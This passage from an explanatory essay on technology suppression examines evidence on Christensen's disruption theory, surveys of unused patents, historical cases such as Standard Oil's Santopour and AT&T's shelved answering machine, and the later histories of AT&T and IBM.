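Most of the cases failed on overshooting, which experts saw in only 17, so no more than 17 could have passed the whole test. When asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs, one doctor wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, remarks in *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (Digitopoly, 2015) that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. More of the cases would count on a looser reading, in which an able incumbent loses to a product it ignored.

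King and Baatartogtokh counted an element as present if any expert on the case saw it, which favours Christensen. But this rule rarely mattered, because there were 79 experts for 77 cases, so few cases had more than one. According to e-Literate, 58 per cent of the experts were academics. Some experts were probably wrong about a case, but random errors would have to be very common for most cases to be true matches when the study found only seven.

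The third row matters most for the question of shelving. In 30 cases, experts thought that the established firms could not have responded. American law schools, for example, could not move fully online, because the American Bar Association limits how much online teaching an accredited school may offer. Postal services lacked the skills, and the freedom over prices and labour, to beat AOL at email. These firms did not shelve or neglect the technology. In at least 30 per cent of the cases, King and Baatartogtokh also found a "gold rush", in which established firms tried the new business as readily as anyone else, but there were so many newcomers that some were bound to find its best version. King and Baatartogtokh did not ask the experts whether managers had seen the threat coming, so we cannot tell from their figures which firms underrated a technology and which held it back.

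King and Christopher Tucci had earlier found that disk-drive makers with more experience in the older drive sizes were more likely to enter the new ones. Christensen generally responded to such statistical work by arguing that its measures were too blunt and that careful case studies repeatedly showed the pattern. King and Baatartogtokh went through the cases one by one partly to address that argument.

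### Lepore and the histories

In *What the gospel of innovation gets wrong*, a 2014 New Yorker essay, the historian Jill Lepore disputed Christensen's case studies. She called them "handpicked" and argued that the outcome of a case often depended on when Christensen stopped the story. For example, many of the start-ups that had beaten older drive makers later disappeared, while Seagate thrived. Lepore argued that long-run success went to manufacturers that were good at steady improvement, whether or not they had been first with a new drive size.

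Christensen replied in a Bloomberg interview that later books and articles had already dealt with every point in the essay. His reply answers some of the criticism of the theory but not the complaint about the histories. Seagate is a mixed case on either account. In 1993 Christensen wrote that Seagate had fallen to a weak third in drives for personal computers, and that buying Control Data's disk-drive business in 1989 had saved it. Seagate lost the market the theory predicted it would lose, but used its money to buy a position in another.

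Christensen also complained that people used "disruptive" for any new threat, and later narrowed the term in public. According to Fortune (2020), Uber did not qualify because it had not started with customers whom the taxi industry neglected. But Konno, after reading 149 documents on the theory, concludes that Christensen never gave a rigorous definition. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can always say afterwards that a case that contradicts it was not disruptive.

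### Waiting to see which technologies matter

Gans accepts that established firms have a blind spot but argues on the economics blog Digitopoly that it can be reasonable, because the vast majority of technologies that start out worse stay worse. If they all eventually took over their markets, established firms would have noticed the pattern and would adopt them early.

Waiting can save an established firm money. Suppose twenty inferior technologies appear, and one will eventually take the market. Trying each one costs the established firm $5 million, because it disappoints existing customers, but costs a start-up only $1 million. The firm would spend $100 million to find the winner itself. If it lets twenty start-ups try one each and then buys the winner for $40 million, it saves $60 million, and the start-ups together earn twice what they spent. Firms that follow this strategy look negligent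 for years and then suddenly active. Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu found this pattern among speech-recognition firms, with competition followed by cooperation.

Waiting works for an established firm only if the winning newcomer will sell or license rather than try to take the whole market, or if the firm can catch up despite the newcomer's lead in experience.

### What would show the theory wrong

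In the economic models, an incumbent's pace depends on how much profit the new product would replace and whether a rival could get there first. For Christensen, it depends on who wants the product. When a firm's best customers ask for a product that will replace what they buy now, the replacement effect should slow the firm down unless rivals press it, but Christensen would expect the firm to lead, as established drive makers did in sustaining technologies. He would still expect the firm to be late with a cheap product that none of its customers want, even though the product takes few existing sales and the firm has little profit to protect. Applying his account to AI means asking whether an incumbent's highest-paying customers want it.

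Christensen also recommended giving a disruptive product to a separate unit, small enough for small orders to matter. In the economic models, this would make no difference, because the parent's total profit is the same whichever unit runs the project. Quantum's rescue by its subsidiary fits Christensen's advice, but it is only one case.

It would count against the theory if company memos showed that managers had correctly forecast the takeover and held the product back to protect sales, because that would be shelving. Igami's finding on cannibalisation is already some evidence of this in the industry where the theory began. It would also count against the theory if established firms were just as slow with products that their best customers wanted, or if newcomers won no more often than expected from their number.

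All of these tests require someone to label a technology disruptive before its fate is known. Christensen did this at least twice, and was wrong both times. In 1995, Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive as their predecessors had ignored earlier sizes. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in print, they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. The 2.5-inch drive survived, and manufacturers eventually stopped making the 1.8-inch one. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging, but better scanners confined it to specialised uses such as prenatal care. Christensen also co-wrote a teaching case about a start-up with a camera as thin as a credit card, whose managers hoped that large companies would ignore it. An established competitor noticed the camera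 and brought out a better one, and the start-up left the market.

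## Unused patents and proven cases of suppression

The managers Christensen studied overlooked products that their customers did not want. Deliberate suppression is harder to document, partly because American law lets a firm patent an invention without using it.

### The right to leave a patent unused

Patents began as favours from the English Crown, which gave inventors a temporary monopoly in return for a promise to put the invention to use. Some American judges still held a similar view in the nineteenth century. Saunders and Levine quote Judge Blodgett, who wrote in 1886 that a patent owner had to use the invention or let others use it on reasonable terms.

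In *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), the US Supreme Court upheld an injunction protecting an unused patent. Eastern owned a patent on a machine for making paper bags but did not use it. When Eastern sued Continental for infringement, Continental argued that a court should not protect an idle patent with an injunction. The Court saw nothing unreasonable in keeping old machines to save the expense of replacing them, and held that a patent owner, like any owner of property, may use the patent or not "without question of motive".

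Justice William Douglas attacked this rule in his dissent in *Special Equipment v. Coe* (1945). The inventor of a pear-canning machine wanted a separate patent on part of it, so that competitors could not build something similar around that part. Most of the justices saw no issue of suppression. Douglas argued that a patent is a privilege the public grants for a public purpose, and that the 1908 decision had put the owner's interest first. "The result is that suppression of patents has become commonplace," he wrote.

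The majority view prevailed. In another case that year, the Court found that Hartford-Empire, which made glass-making machinery, had illegally conspired to monopolise its industry. According to the trial court, the company had threatened small competitors with lawsuits they could not afford until they gave it exclusive licences. But the Supreme Court repeated that a patent owner need not use an invention or let others use it, and Congress later wrote much the same rule into the Patent Act. American law can therefore punish a firm for threatening rivals or colluding with them, but rarely for not using its own patent.

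Judges have made a few exceptions for health and safety. In 1871 a court refused to stop Brooklyn from using a patented fire-hose coupling that the patent's owner had neither used nor licensed. In 1934 another court refused to shut down Milwaukee's sewage plant over a patent that its owner was not using, because the city would have had to dump raw sewage into Lake Michigan.

### How many patents lie unused

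Surveys of inventors give some idea of whether Douglas was right. Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, report that the first PatVal survey of European inventors found that about 36 per cent of granted patents were neither used by their owners nor licensed. For the follow-up, PatVal2, they surveyed inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the United States and Japan between 2009 and 2011. They asked about applications from 2003 to 2005 that firms and others had made to the European Patent Office.

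The survey covered 22,567 patent applications. The shares below are based on 8,144 of these, all filed by companies and either granted or still pending, whose inventors could say what had happened to the patent. Torrisi and colleagues counted a patent as "used" if the firm had put it into a product or production process, licensed it, sold it or founded a new company on it. They called an unused patent "blocking" if the inventor rated stopping competitors as an important reason for filing, and "sleeping" if not.

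| Patents held by or in | In use (%) | Unused, blocking (%) | Unused, sleeping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 60.6 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Firms with under 100 employees | 76.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| Firms with 100 to 249 employees | 77.0 | 15.5 | 7.4 |
| Firms with 250 or more employees | 56.2 | 29.5 | 14.3 |
| Consumer goods and construction | 75.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 |
| Process engineering | 66.9 | 22.3 | 10.8 |
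| Electrical engineering | 59.6 | 26.8 | 13.5 |
| Mechanical engineering | 59.1 | 26.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruments | 59.0 | 26.6 | 14.5 |
| Chemicals and pharmaceuticals | 52.9 | 32.6 | 14.5 |

Firms used the patents they filed to block competitors about as often as they used the others. Inventors rated blocking as an important reason for filing 67 per cent of all the patents, and 39.4 per cent of all the patents were unused. If blocking and use were unrelated, about 26.4 per cent would be both blocking and unused, and the actual figure is 26.3 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that companies suppress about a quarter of what they patent, or that big firms do so twice as often as small ones.

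The same calculation also holds almost exactly for large and small firms separately. Large firms hold more unused blocking patents mainly because they leave more patents of every kind unused. They may do so to protect existing sales, as Arrow's replacement effect would predict, or because they file so many patents that they lose track of some. Torrisi and colleagues suspect that large firms often lose track of patents, since they also have more sleeping patents, which bring no strategic benefit.

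As Gilbert noted, a firm that holds a patent to block others isn't necessarily hiding a better product. A glue maker might patent five formulas that work about as well as the one it sells, to stop others from selling close copies. Patent researchers call this building a fence. It is common in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where a few patents can cover a whole product, and this may be why that field has the most unused blocking patents in the table.

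Patents may also go unused for more innocent reasons, such as the firm failing to turn the invention into a product or to find anyone who wanted a licence. Most of the applications were only four to eight years old when the inventors answered, and half were still pending, so some of the inventions were probably on their way to market. Some owners offer licences openly. In Germany, owners pay lower renewal fees if they agree to license anyone who offers reasonable compensation, and they make this commitment for about 6 per cent of granted applications.

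The survey is most informative about the third of the four questions, whether the owner held the technology back. Torrisi and colleagues did not establish whether the unused inventions worked at a price people would pay, or whether anyone had been refused a licence. A figure for non-use is therefore at best an upper limit on suppression through patents.

Patents were also more likely to be in use when the inventor knew of one competitor pursuing the same invention, and more likely to be blocking and unused when there were several. Gilbert expected preemption to be pointless against many rivals, but only if each had its own way around the patent. Here the rivals were after the same patent, so owning it could keep all of them out.

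### Patents without products

A better test would check whether patents lead to products on sale. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2023) reports the research on US consumer goods that Kellogg Insight summarised. It uses checkout data from about 35,000 firms, 15 per cent of which had ever applied for a patent. The researchers compared the wording of patents with product descriptions to match each firm's patents to the kinds of goods it sold, such as batteries or nappies. They could then see whether a firm that filed more patents in one category went on to launch more products there.

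Argente and colleagues found that, on average, a 10 per cent rise in patent filings was followed by only a 0.4 per cent rise in new products the next year. The rise was about 0.6 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms by sales and about 0.3 per cent for the largest fifth. The researchers considered whether market leaders simply take longer to launch products, or file patents to license them, and concluded that neither explained the gap.

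The study also found that the extra revenue small firms earned after filing patents came entirely from new products, while market leaders earned more than their new products could account for. The drop in competitors' launches that Kellogg Insight described followed only the leaders' filings. *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, again reports these differences.

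This is the best statistical evidence that established firms use patents to hold off competition without selling anything new, but it isn't proof. Leaders may file more patents in categories where good ideas are running out, and their rivals would launch fewer products there anyway. The study controlled for trends in each category, but those trends may not affect every firm equally.

Argente and colleagues built a model to estimate how many patents are "strategic", meaning that they deter rivals without leading to a product. They put the share at 61.6 per cent for the average firm and 83.5 per cent for the largest. These figures are hard to reconcile with inventors' answers in PatVal2, where only about 24 per cent of patents in consumer goods and construction were unused, the lowest share in any field. The two groups of patents differ, since a firm will probably pay for a European application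 only when it has some hope for the invention. The measures differ even more, because an inventor whose idea improved an existing detergent or lowered its production cost would report the patent as used even if no new barcode appeared. Argente and colleagues tried to screen out patents on production methods, but their higher estimates still depend on treating the absence of a new product as evidence of strategy.

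Their estimate of the damage is much smaller, with strategic patents reducing creative destruction, the rate at which better products displace old ones, by 2.5 per cent compared with a world that did not allow them. This may be partly because market leaders' patents tend to cover weaker ideas. Later inventors cite these patents less, and the patents' wording is closer to that of earlier ones. Much of what large consumer-goods firms keep off the shelves may therefore be minor variations.

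Firms generally benefit from using their patents. ECGI's *Patents that work for a living*, an article by three finance researchers, describes a similar match between patents and product launches for US public companies from 2002 to 2022. Companies that put more of their recent patents into products later gained sales and market share. A typical difference between firms in patent use corresponded to a gain of around one percentage point over three years. Almost all the benefit came from high-value patents, and it was larger in competitive markets. A firm that shelves a valuable invention therefore usually gives up sales and market share, but it gives up less if it has few competitors.

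Market leaders whose rivals can invent around their patents may still be able to get regulations changed. *Barriers to Creative Destruction* (Baslandze, 2021), a review of research on large firms, describes Italian data covering more than four million companies. The leading firms in each industry and region filed fewer patents for their size than lower-ranked firms and employed more local politicians. Firms with political connections grew but did not become more productive. The review also cites a cross-country study in which lobbying slowed the spread of new technologies, especially when established firms had invested in the technology being replaced.

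### Cases from courts and archives

Unlike statistics, a memo can sometimes show what a manager was thinking. Saunders and Levine drew their forty cases from lawsuits, published reports and histories, some of which quote company memos. The type of invention did not help them predict suppression. They also expected more suppression in industries dominated by a few firms, and their cases seemed to fit, but they lacked the market data to be sure.

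The cases vary in strength. In one, a US government laboratory had patented a protein that would reduce the dose of an expensive anaemia drug, and the drug's maker, Amgen, turned it down. The evidence that Amgen wanted to protect its sales is an email from a licensing officer at the laboratory. In another, the inventor of a machine that fitted plastic bags inside one another accused Exxon of taking an exclusive licence to squeeze the inventor out, but the judge found too little evidence of that. In other cases, a company bought a rival product and then neglected it. Researchers have since studied this practice in the drug industry, where they call it "killer acquisitions".

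Three of the better-known histories, one of which contains two separate technologies, give these answers to the four questions:

| Technology | Worked at a fair price? | Managers knew the threat? | Chose not to sell or license? | Others could go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liggett's XA cigarette | Promising in mice | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Fluorescent lamps | Unclear before 1938 | Yes | For some years | Yes |
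| Fuel from coal | Unclear | Yes | Largely, outside Germany | Not easily |
| Santopour, an oil additive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, while the patents held |

In the 1960s, researchers at the tobacco company Liggett & Myers believed they had found which parts of cigarette smoke cause cancer and how to remove them. Liggett patented the process and named the resulting cigarette XA. By 1979 the company considered the work a success, but it never sold the cigarette. James Mold, its assistant research director, said Liggett held back because selling a safer cigarette would have implied that its other cigarettes were dangerous, and because someone at Philip Morris had warned Liggett's president that "they would clobber us" if Liggett went ahead. Mold also said that after 1975 lawyers attended every meeting on the project and collected the notes.

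Saunders and Levine take this account from a complaint that San Francisco filed against the tobacco companies in 1996, so it is one side's version, though it quotes Mold and Liggett's own documents. It leaves little doubt about the motive, but it is less certain that XA would have saved lives, because researchers tested it by painting smoke residue on mice. The motive is unusual because, although Liggett may have worried about lost sales, it had more to fear from admitting the harm its existing product did. The same fear could stop a firm from selling a safer version of almost any product, even if the new version would take no customers from the old one.

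Engineers widely understood the basic technology of fluorescent lighting in the 1920s, but General Electric and Westinghouse, the leading American lamp makers, decided to sell as many ordinary bulbs as the market would take before introducing it. Electricity companies also pressed them to wait, because a lamp several times more efficient might reduce demand for power. In 1938 a smaller competitor, Sylvania, succeeded with fluorescent lamps and threatened to become the leading seller, and the two large firms then brought out their own.

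This matches the economic models, in which a monopolist that had been waiting launches once a rival has arrived. The length of the delay is hard to determine, because knowing the basic technology is far from having a lamp that a shop would buy, and Saunders and Levine do not say what year the large firms could have sold one at a reasonable price. They describe a clearer example from the same industry, longer-lasting bulbs, which required no new invention. An international cartel of lamp makers set up a testing laboratory in Switzerland, officially to standardise quality, and used it to keep bulbs from lasting too long.

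In 1929 the American oil company Standard Oil and the German chemical company I.G. Farben agreed to keep out of each other's business. Outside Germany, Standard got control of Farben's hydrogenation processes, which could turn coal into liquid fuel. According to Saunders and Levine, Standard showed little interest in using the processes and more in keeping them from threatening oil. It drew other refiners into patent pools, which discouraged them from making synthetic fuel. This may have been a major case of suppression, or Standard may have judged correctly that fuel from coal could not compete with fuel from oil. Saunders and Levine do not give the cost figures needed to tell which.

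The Santopour case was much smaller, but the evidence for it is far better. In 1932 Standard obtained exclusive rights to Paraflow, a Farben additive that helps oil flow in the cold. Santopour, a competing additive, was cheaper and worked better. Standard arranged to acquire the patent rights to Santopour and then considered raising its price or diluting it, until an internal memo pointed out that "the real reason for the change would be obvious to the trade". The memo instead recommended retiring Santopour quickly and quietly, and Standard withdrew it.

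In this case, an engine oil additive already on the market was better than the firm's own, managers discussed the threat in writing, and the patents kept others from making it, so the public lost the better additive. The answers to all four questions are this clear in few recorded cases.

### The case against suppression

Other historians of technology think that most such stories misread the evidence. *Are Patents used to Suppress Useful Technology?* (2005), by John Howells, a management scholar at Aarhus, is the fullest statement of this view. It re-examines the historical cases behind two influential articles. Richard Dunford argued in 1987 that firms suppress technology to control the resources they depend on, and much of Saunders and Levine's list of tactics, including patent pools and mass filing to fence in competitors, draws on his article. Robert Merges and Richard Nelson argued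 in 1990 that patent offices often grant the first inventor in a field too broad a patent, which then holds back everyone who wants to improve on the invention.

An early invention is rarely ready to sell and needs funding for years of further work. Howells argues that a patent protects that work much as a mining claim protects a prospector, who can dig without worrying that others will rush in at the first sign of gold. Howells calls this a development prospect. The patent system is meant to keep others out for a time, so a firm that collects related patents and refuses to share them may simply be trying to develop a technology in an orderly way. Howells (2003) had already argued in *Innovation and the exploitation of intellectual property law* that several of Dunford's examples show firms doing this. On this view, the real abuse is of the legal system, for example when firms lobby to tilt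 patent law in their favour.

Merges and Nelson relied on four famous disputes over Edison's carbon filament, George Selden's automobile patent, the Wright brothers' method of warping an aircraft's wings, and radio, where different companies held patents that all of them needed. Howells accepts that patents and development clashed badly in these industries, but blames a specific failure by patent offices or courts in each case. If he is right, each failure needs its own remedy, and narrowing all patents would be a mistake.

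Howells also has an explanation for why so many scholars got this wrong. Economists tend to treat any patent as a monopoly, but a patent covers only one invention and leaves rivals free to sell something else. American competition authorities were hostile to patents for decades for the same reason. Some of the older histories that later writers rely on are also confused about what competition between patent owners means.

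Katznelson and Howells (2021), in *Do Patents Alleged to be 'Overly-broad' and of 'Dubious Validity' Retard Innovation?*, re-examine the Selden patent by looking at how the car business developed at the time. *John Howells*, a profile on the patent-law news site IPWatchdog, lists the lamp, aircraft, radio and car industries as the subjects of their joint project. It also mentions an article in which they call the patent hold-up of early aviation a myth.

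These arguments seriously weaken some of the evidence. Edison and the Wrights, for instance, wanted to sell what they had patented, so their lawsuits are poor examples of shelving even if they delayed other inventors. The arguments fit Standard Oil's fuel patents less easily. Howells's reading would be the natural one if Standard was spending heavily on turning coal into fuel, but Saunders and Levine describe something closer to a company collecting patents and doing little with them, in which case there was no development to protect.

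Santopour doesn't fit Howells's account, because it needed no further development. Howells rejects most claims of suppression but not all, so a few such cases would not refute the article. They do suggest that the best place to look for suppression is among finished products that a competitor has bought, because development costs can't explain why those were shelved.

Some evidence also suggests that large firms' patents hinder others. *Patents, industry control, and the rise of the giant American corporation*, by Scott and Spadavecchia, uses congressional hearings from 1912 and three industry studies to show that some early American corporations built monopolies and cartels on patents. Such a cartel could still sell the best technology available, but at a higher price. Argente and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a study of 1,357 patents that came before a US federal appeals court.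 When the court struck down a large owner's patent, small firms built on the invention more often. Those patents had evidently been discouraging others, whether or not their owners were using them.

### How late the technology arrived

Nobody has counted how many suppressed technologies eventually reached buyers, but Saunders and Levine report what happened next in a handful of their cases.

Fluorescent lamps went on general sale in 1938, between ten and twenty years after engineers understood the principle. Longer-lasting bulbs returned during the Depression and the Second World War. AT&T had a working magnetic recorder in 1934, and other companies sold such machines to consumers about a decade later. The longest delay Saunders and Levine report is more than four decades, for AT&T's wireless telephony, and the shortest is four months, for cheaper copies of Bristol-Myers Squibb's anxiety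 drug BuSpar. Hours before its patent on the drug expired in 2000, the company obtained another, on the substance the drug becomes in the body, and used it to keep the copies off the market until a court intervened. The delay brought the company about $200 million.

Owners rarely ended these delays by choice. A competitor forced the lamp makers to act, expiring patents and new entrants broke the bulb cartel, and the US government paid other companies to develop magnetic recorders for the military. A firm that controls every route to a technology can delay it much longer than a firm that controls a single patent, which lasts only about twenty years.

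An estimate that suppression typically delays a technology by ten or twenty years would still be a guess from a few cases. Those cases are also a skewed sample, because historians can date a delay only if the technology eventually appeared, and late enough for somebody to notice.

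## Bell and IBM: inventions kept inside a monopoly

Standard Oil needed patents to take a better oil additive off the market, but AT&T seldom needed them to keep a product out of the telephone business, because it could refuse to connect the product to its network. In 1956 it controlled 85 per cent of the facilities for local calls in the United States and 98 per cent of those for long-distance calls, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. People called the group the Bell System.

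### The answering machine

Bell Labs began funding research on magnetic recording in 1930, as an offshoot of its work on sound for films. The idea was about thirty years old by then, and outside firms, including the Dictaphone Corporation, were pressing Bell to make recorders. In 1934 Clarence Hickman built a telephone answering machine that recorded magnetically. It worked in the laboratory and in limited field tests, but AT&T's management abandoned commercial development.

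Besides Hickman's notebook, Mark Clark found memoranda in the company's archives that explain the decision. As Saunders and Levine summarise them, managers feared that people would use the telephone less if the other party might be recording. They expected businesspeople to stop negotiating by telephone, and everyone to stop using it to discuss anything illegal or immoral. Wiretapping was legal at the time, so callers were already worried about privacy. AT&T also wanted to keep other firms' devices off its lines, and may have worried that moving further into radio and film would attract antitrust lawsuits.

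This is strong evidence of motive, but the threat was probably imaginary, since people kept using the telephone after answering machines became common. The replacement effect assumes that a monopolist knows how an invention will affect its profits, and AT&T's managers seem to have misjudged this when they shelved a working product to protect sales.

The delay was also shorter than some accounts suggest. Hickman's work stayed hidden for the sixty years in the title of Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, but the wait for a recorder was about a decade. Clark wrote that AT&T "actively discouraged" others from developing the technology, but the company could not stop German engineers or American military contractors. AT&T could block answering machines more easily because they had to be connected to a telephone line. Machines based on the phonograph existed from the early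 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms. The first magnetic ones reached the American market in 1953, nearly two decades after Hickman's prototype.

### Modems, MCI and the rules on connection

AT&T's contracts banned customers from attaching anything to its network that the company did not own. *Captured Innovation*, a 2025 law review article by Showalter and Edelson, traces how long that rule survived. Since 1921 a small company called Hush-A-Phone had sold a funnel that fitted over the telephone's mouthpiece and muffled outside noise. AT&T noticed in the 1940s and began telling customers that it would cut off anyone who used one. In 1948 Hush-A-Phone complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies. The FCC found no significant physical harm, but in 1955 it accepted AT&T's argument that the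 funnel made calls sound worse. A federal court overturned that decision in 1956, ruling that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

The rule mattered far more for modems, which turn computer data into signals that a telephone line can carry. Bell Labs engineers invented the modem in 1958 for an American air defence system, and AT&T put one on sale the next year. Other companies could build modems but could not wire them into the network. In 1968 the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, which linked telephones to two-way radios for oil workers and ranchers. AT&T then required anyone using another company's equipment to rent a "protective device" from it, at first for $10 plus $2 a month. Customers who leased Bell's modems did not need one. The FCC dropped this requirement in 1975, and AT&T fought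 the change in court until 1977.

AT&T sold its own modems from 1959 but held back other companies' modems. Showalter and Edelson, who give that date, nevertheless write that AT&T kept modem technology off the market for almost twenty years because it saw no use for it within the telephone system. They also point to the burst of new products after 1977, including the Hayes Smartmodem of 1981, the first modem that let a computer dial directly. The end of the rule must have helped, but the first mass-market personal computers also went on sale in 1977, so demand for modems would have grown anyway.

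MCI, a start-up, wanted to carry calls between Chicago and St Louis over a chain of microwave radio towers. It applied to the FCC at the end of 1963. AT&T's companies objected that nobody had shown a need for more capacity, and MCI waited until August 1969 for its licence. It still had to connect to AT&T's local lines to reach its customers. AT&T refused or delayed connections, then filed its terms with 49 state commissions at once, so MCI had to fight in each of them. MCI had borrowed $64 million, had about $7 million left in cash and was spending $2.4 million a month. In April 1974 an appeals court threw out an order that had forced AT&T to connect MCI, and over the following weekend AT&T disconnected MCI's customers. A few days later the FCC ordered AT&T to reconnect them.

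AT&T used microwave radio rather than shelving it, but resisted letting another company sell the service. It opened a microwave line from New York to Boston in 1947. Showalter and Edelson say that nobody built another commercial microwave line for telephone calls until MCI, but AT&T's own chain of towers reached the west coast in 1951. Gilbert argued that buying out rivals becomes too expensive when there are many of them. A rule about connections stops them all at once, and AT&T's customers paid the legal bills through their telephone charges.

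### Why AT&T shared the transistor

In 1947 Bell Labs invented the transistor, the tiny electronic switch on which modern computers depend. In 1952 AT&T began licensing its transistor patents to other companies and teaching them the technology at symposia. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor then spread much faster, and that both the licences and the teaching mattered. A later cut in royalties made no further difference.

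AT&T hid Hickman's recorder, but it had good commercial reasons to share the transistor. Transistors could replace the bulky, unreliable vacuum tubes in its own network, and most other uses of transistors, such as radios and hearing aids, were in markets where AT&T had no sales to lose. An answering machine, by contrast, would have let customers connect to its network a device that AT&T did not control.

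AT&T also had a legal reason to license its inventions, because in January 1949 the US government had sued to break up the Bell System, partly for refusing to license patents. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, later credited that lawsuit with letting independent chip companies "really get started". AT&T's commercial interests and the lawsuit both favoured licensing, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. In the 1930s, antitrust law may instead have held back a technology, if the risk of a lawsuit helped persuade AT&T not to sell recorders. A monopolist under legal threat has reason to license its inventions, but also to avoid using them to enter new markets.

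AT&T also spent heavily on some new technologies that challenged its business, but it resisted packet switching, the method on which the internet runs. Packet switching breaks data into small chunks so that many users can share a line. AT&T leased whole lines and charged for the time, so packet switching undercut its prices. In 1971 it turned down an offer to run ARPANET, the US military's experimental network and a forerunner of the internet, saying it did not fit its business strategy. Paul Baran, a pioneer of packet switching, recalled that AT&T fought the idea "tooth and nail".

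By 1978, however, AT&T was applying for permission to build its own packet network. Net 1000 opened in 1982 and was meant to grow into a replacement for the whole telephone system. AT&T spent about $1 billion on it. The network was unreliable, cost several times as much as its competitors', and did not offer the simple connections that businesses wanted for the computers they already owned. AT&T closed it in 1986. The amount AT&T spent makes it unlikely that the company was trying to suppress packet switching. The failure looks more like the kind Henderson and Clark described, in which a firm's old habits shape how it designs a new product. AT&T was used to running the entire service end to end, and it designed Net 1000 the same way.

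### IBM after System/360

IBM dominated the market for punched-card machines from the 1930s, but in the early 1960s it faced strong competition in electronic computers from Honeywell, Sperry Rand and General Electric. In 1964 it introduced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that shared one design, so customers could start small and expand later. System/360 made almost everything else IBM offered obsolete, but IBM's annual profit more than doubled, from $431 million in 1964 to $934 million in 1969. Economic models would predict the launch, because rivals were already threatening the old machines and the new ones greatly enlarged the market.

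Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, said the company could not again "obsolete virtually our entire installed revenue base at one time". He also made it a policy never to announce a technology that would take up more than 25 per cent of IBM's production. By this time IBM was on its way to holding more than 80 per cent of the US mainframe market.

Watson's remark is rare evidence of a manager openly planning around cannibalisation. But his policy limited how fast IBM changed, not which inventions it could sell. IBM also had other reasons for caution, such as the strain on its factories from having just replaced nearly all its products.

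According to Showalter and Edelson, IBM also largely stopped developing major new software for nearly a decade, although its researchers kept proposing ideas. One of them published a new way of organising databases, but IBM did not sell a product based on it until about ten years later. Watson's limit on production doesn't explain that delay, because copying software takes almost no factory capacity. IBM had let its researcher publish the idea, so it could not keep others from using it. The company that became Oracle was founded in 1977 to build such a database.

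IBM limited the market for software by charging a single price for the computer, its programs, training and support, which gave customers little reason to buy programs from anyone else. Competitors complained, the Justice Department investigated, and IBM's lawyers concluded that the practice would not survive a court challenge. In late 1968 IBM announced that it would sell most software and services separately. Its engineers had to divide the software into parts with well-documented connections between them, which also made it easier for outsiders to write programs for IBM machines. The government sued anyway in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, but IBM kept selling most software and services separately.

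By 1980 the United States had more than 6,000 independent software companies, and sales of packaged software exceeded $2.7 billion. IBM's decision probably sped up the growth of an industry that already existed. Showalter and Edelson say they know of no such companies at the time of IBM's announcement, but their article mentions Applied Data Research, which received the first software patent in 1968 and sued IBM the next year. IBM did not shelve its programs, since it supplied them to every customer, but its pricing left other companies with little to sell.

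### The case for "captured innovation"

Showalter, an antitrust lawyer at the US Justice Department, and Edelson, who teaches at Northeastern University, use these histories to argue that technology monopolies invent a great deal but restrict what they release. In their account, a monopolist keeps a new technology off the market for as long as it can, then releases it only in a form tied to its existing product. They call this "captured innovation" and argue that antitrust enforcement or a new competitor can end it. Their third case is Google's work on language models.

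The answers to the four questions are less uniform than their thesis suggests:

| Technology | Worked at a fair price? | Managers knew the threat? | Chose not to sell or license? | Others could go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering machine, 1934 | Worked, price unknown | They believed in one | Yes | Not on AT&T's lines |
| Modem | Yes | Probably | No | At a disadvantage until 1977 |
| Packet switching | Yes, by the 1970s | Yes | Until about 1978 | Yes, with FCC approval |
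| Transistor | Yes, for some uses | Little threat | No | Yes, under licence |
| System/360 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with their own computers |
| IBM's database idea | Unclear | Unclear | For about ten years | Yes |

Packet switching fits both steps of the thesis best, because AT&T avoided it for years and then built a version around its own network, although AT&T had not invented it. The answering machine fits the first step, and the modem partly fits the second. System/360 contradicts the thesis unless IBM had not yet secured its hold on the computer market, and Showalter and Edelson do say that competition pushed IBM to build it. Their argument therefore applies to firms with secure monopolies, which is close to what Arrow's model predicts.

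Showalter and Edelson's choice of cases also favors their thesis, because they picked three dominant firms whose inventions later flourished elsewhere. A monopolist that released its inventions promptly, or whose shelved idea was worthless, would not have been included. Their history of AT&T leaves out the transistor. They also count communication satellites and mobile telephone networks among the inventions that AT&T failed to sell first, although the government set up a separate company for satellites in 1962, and mobile networks needed radio frequencies that only the FCC could assign.

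A fairer test would start from everything Bell Labs invented. An FCC investigation in 1934 partly did this, finding that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using the inventions covered by 4,225 of them, or 46 per cent. That is lower than the roughly 60 per cent that Torrisi and colleagues found for companies in recent decades. But Bell Labs did basic research in fields far from telephones, so inventions that AT&T had no use for may explain much of the gap.

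AT&T was also an unusual monopolist because regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return. It could therefore pay for research without having to sell the results. Few other firms could keep inventing on that scale for so long while using so little of what they invented.

### The 1956 decree

The government's 1949 lawsuit gave economists a way to measure what Bell's patents were worth to other inventors. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a breakup. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge, except to three large companies that already exchanged patents with it. This opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all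 US patents in force. About 58 per cent were mainly useful in other industries.

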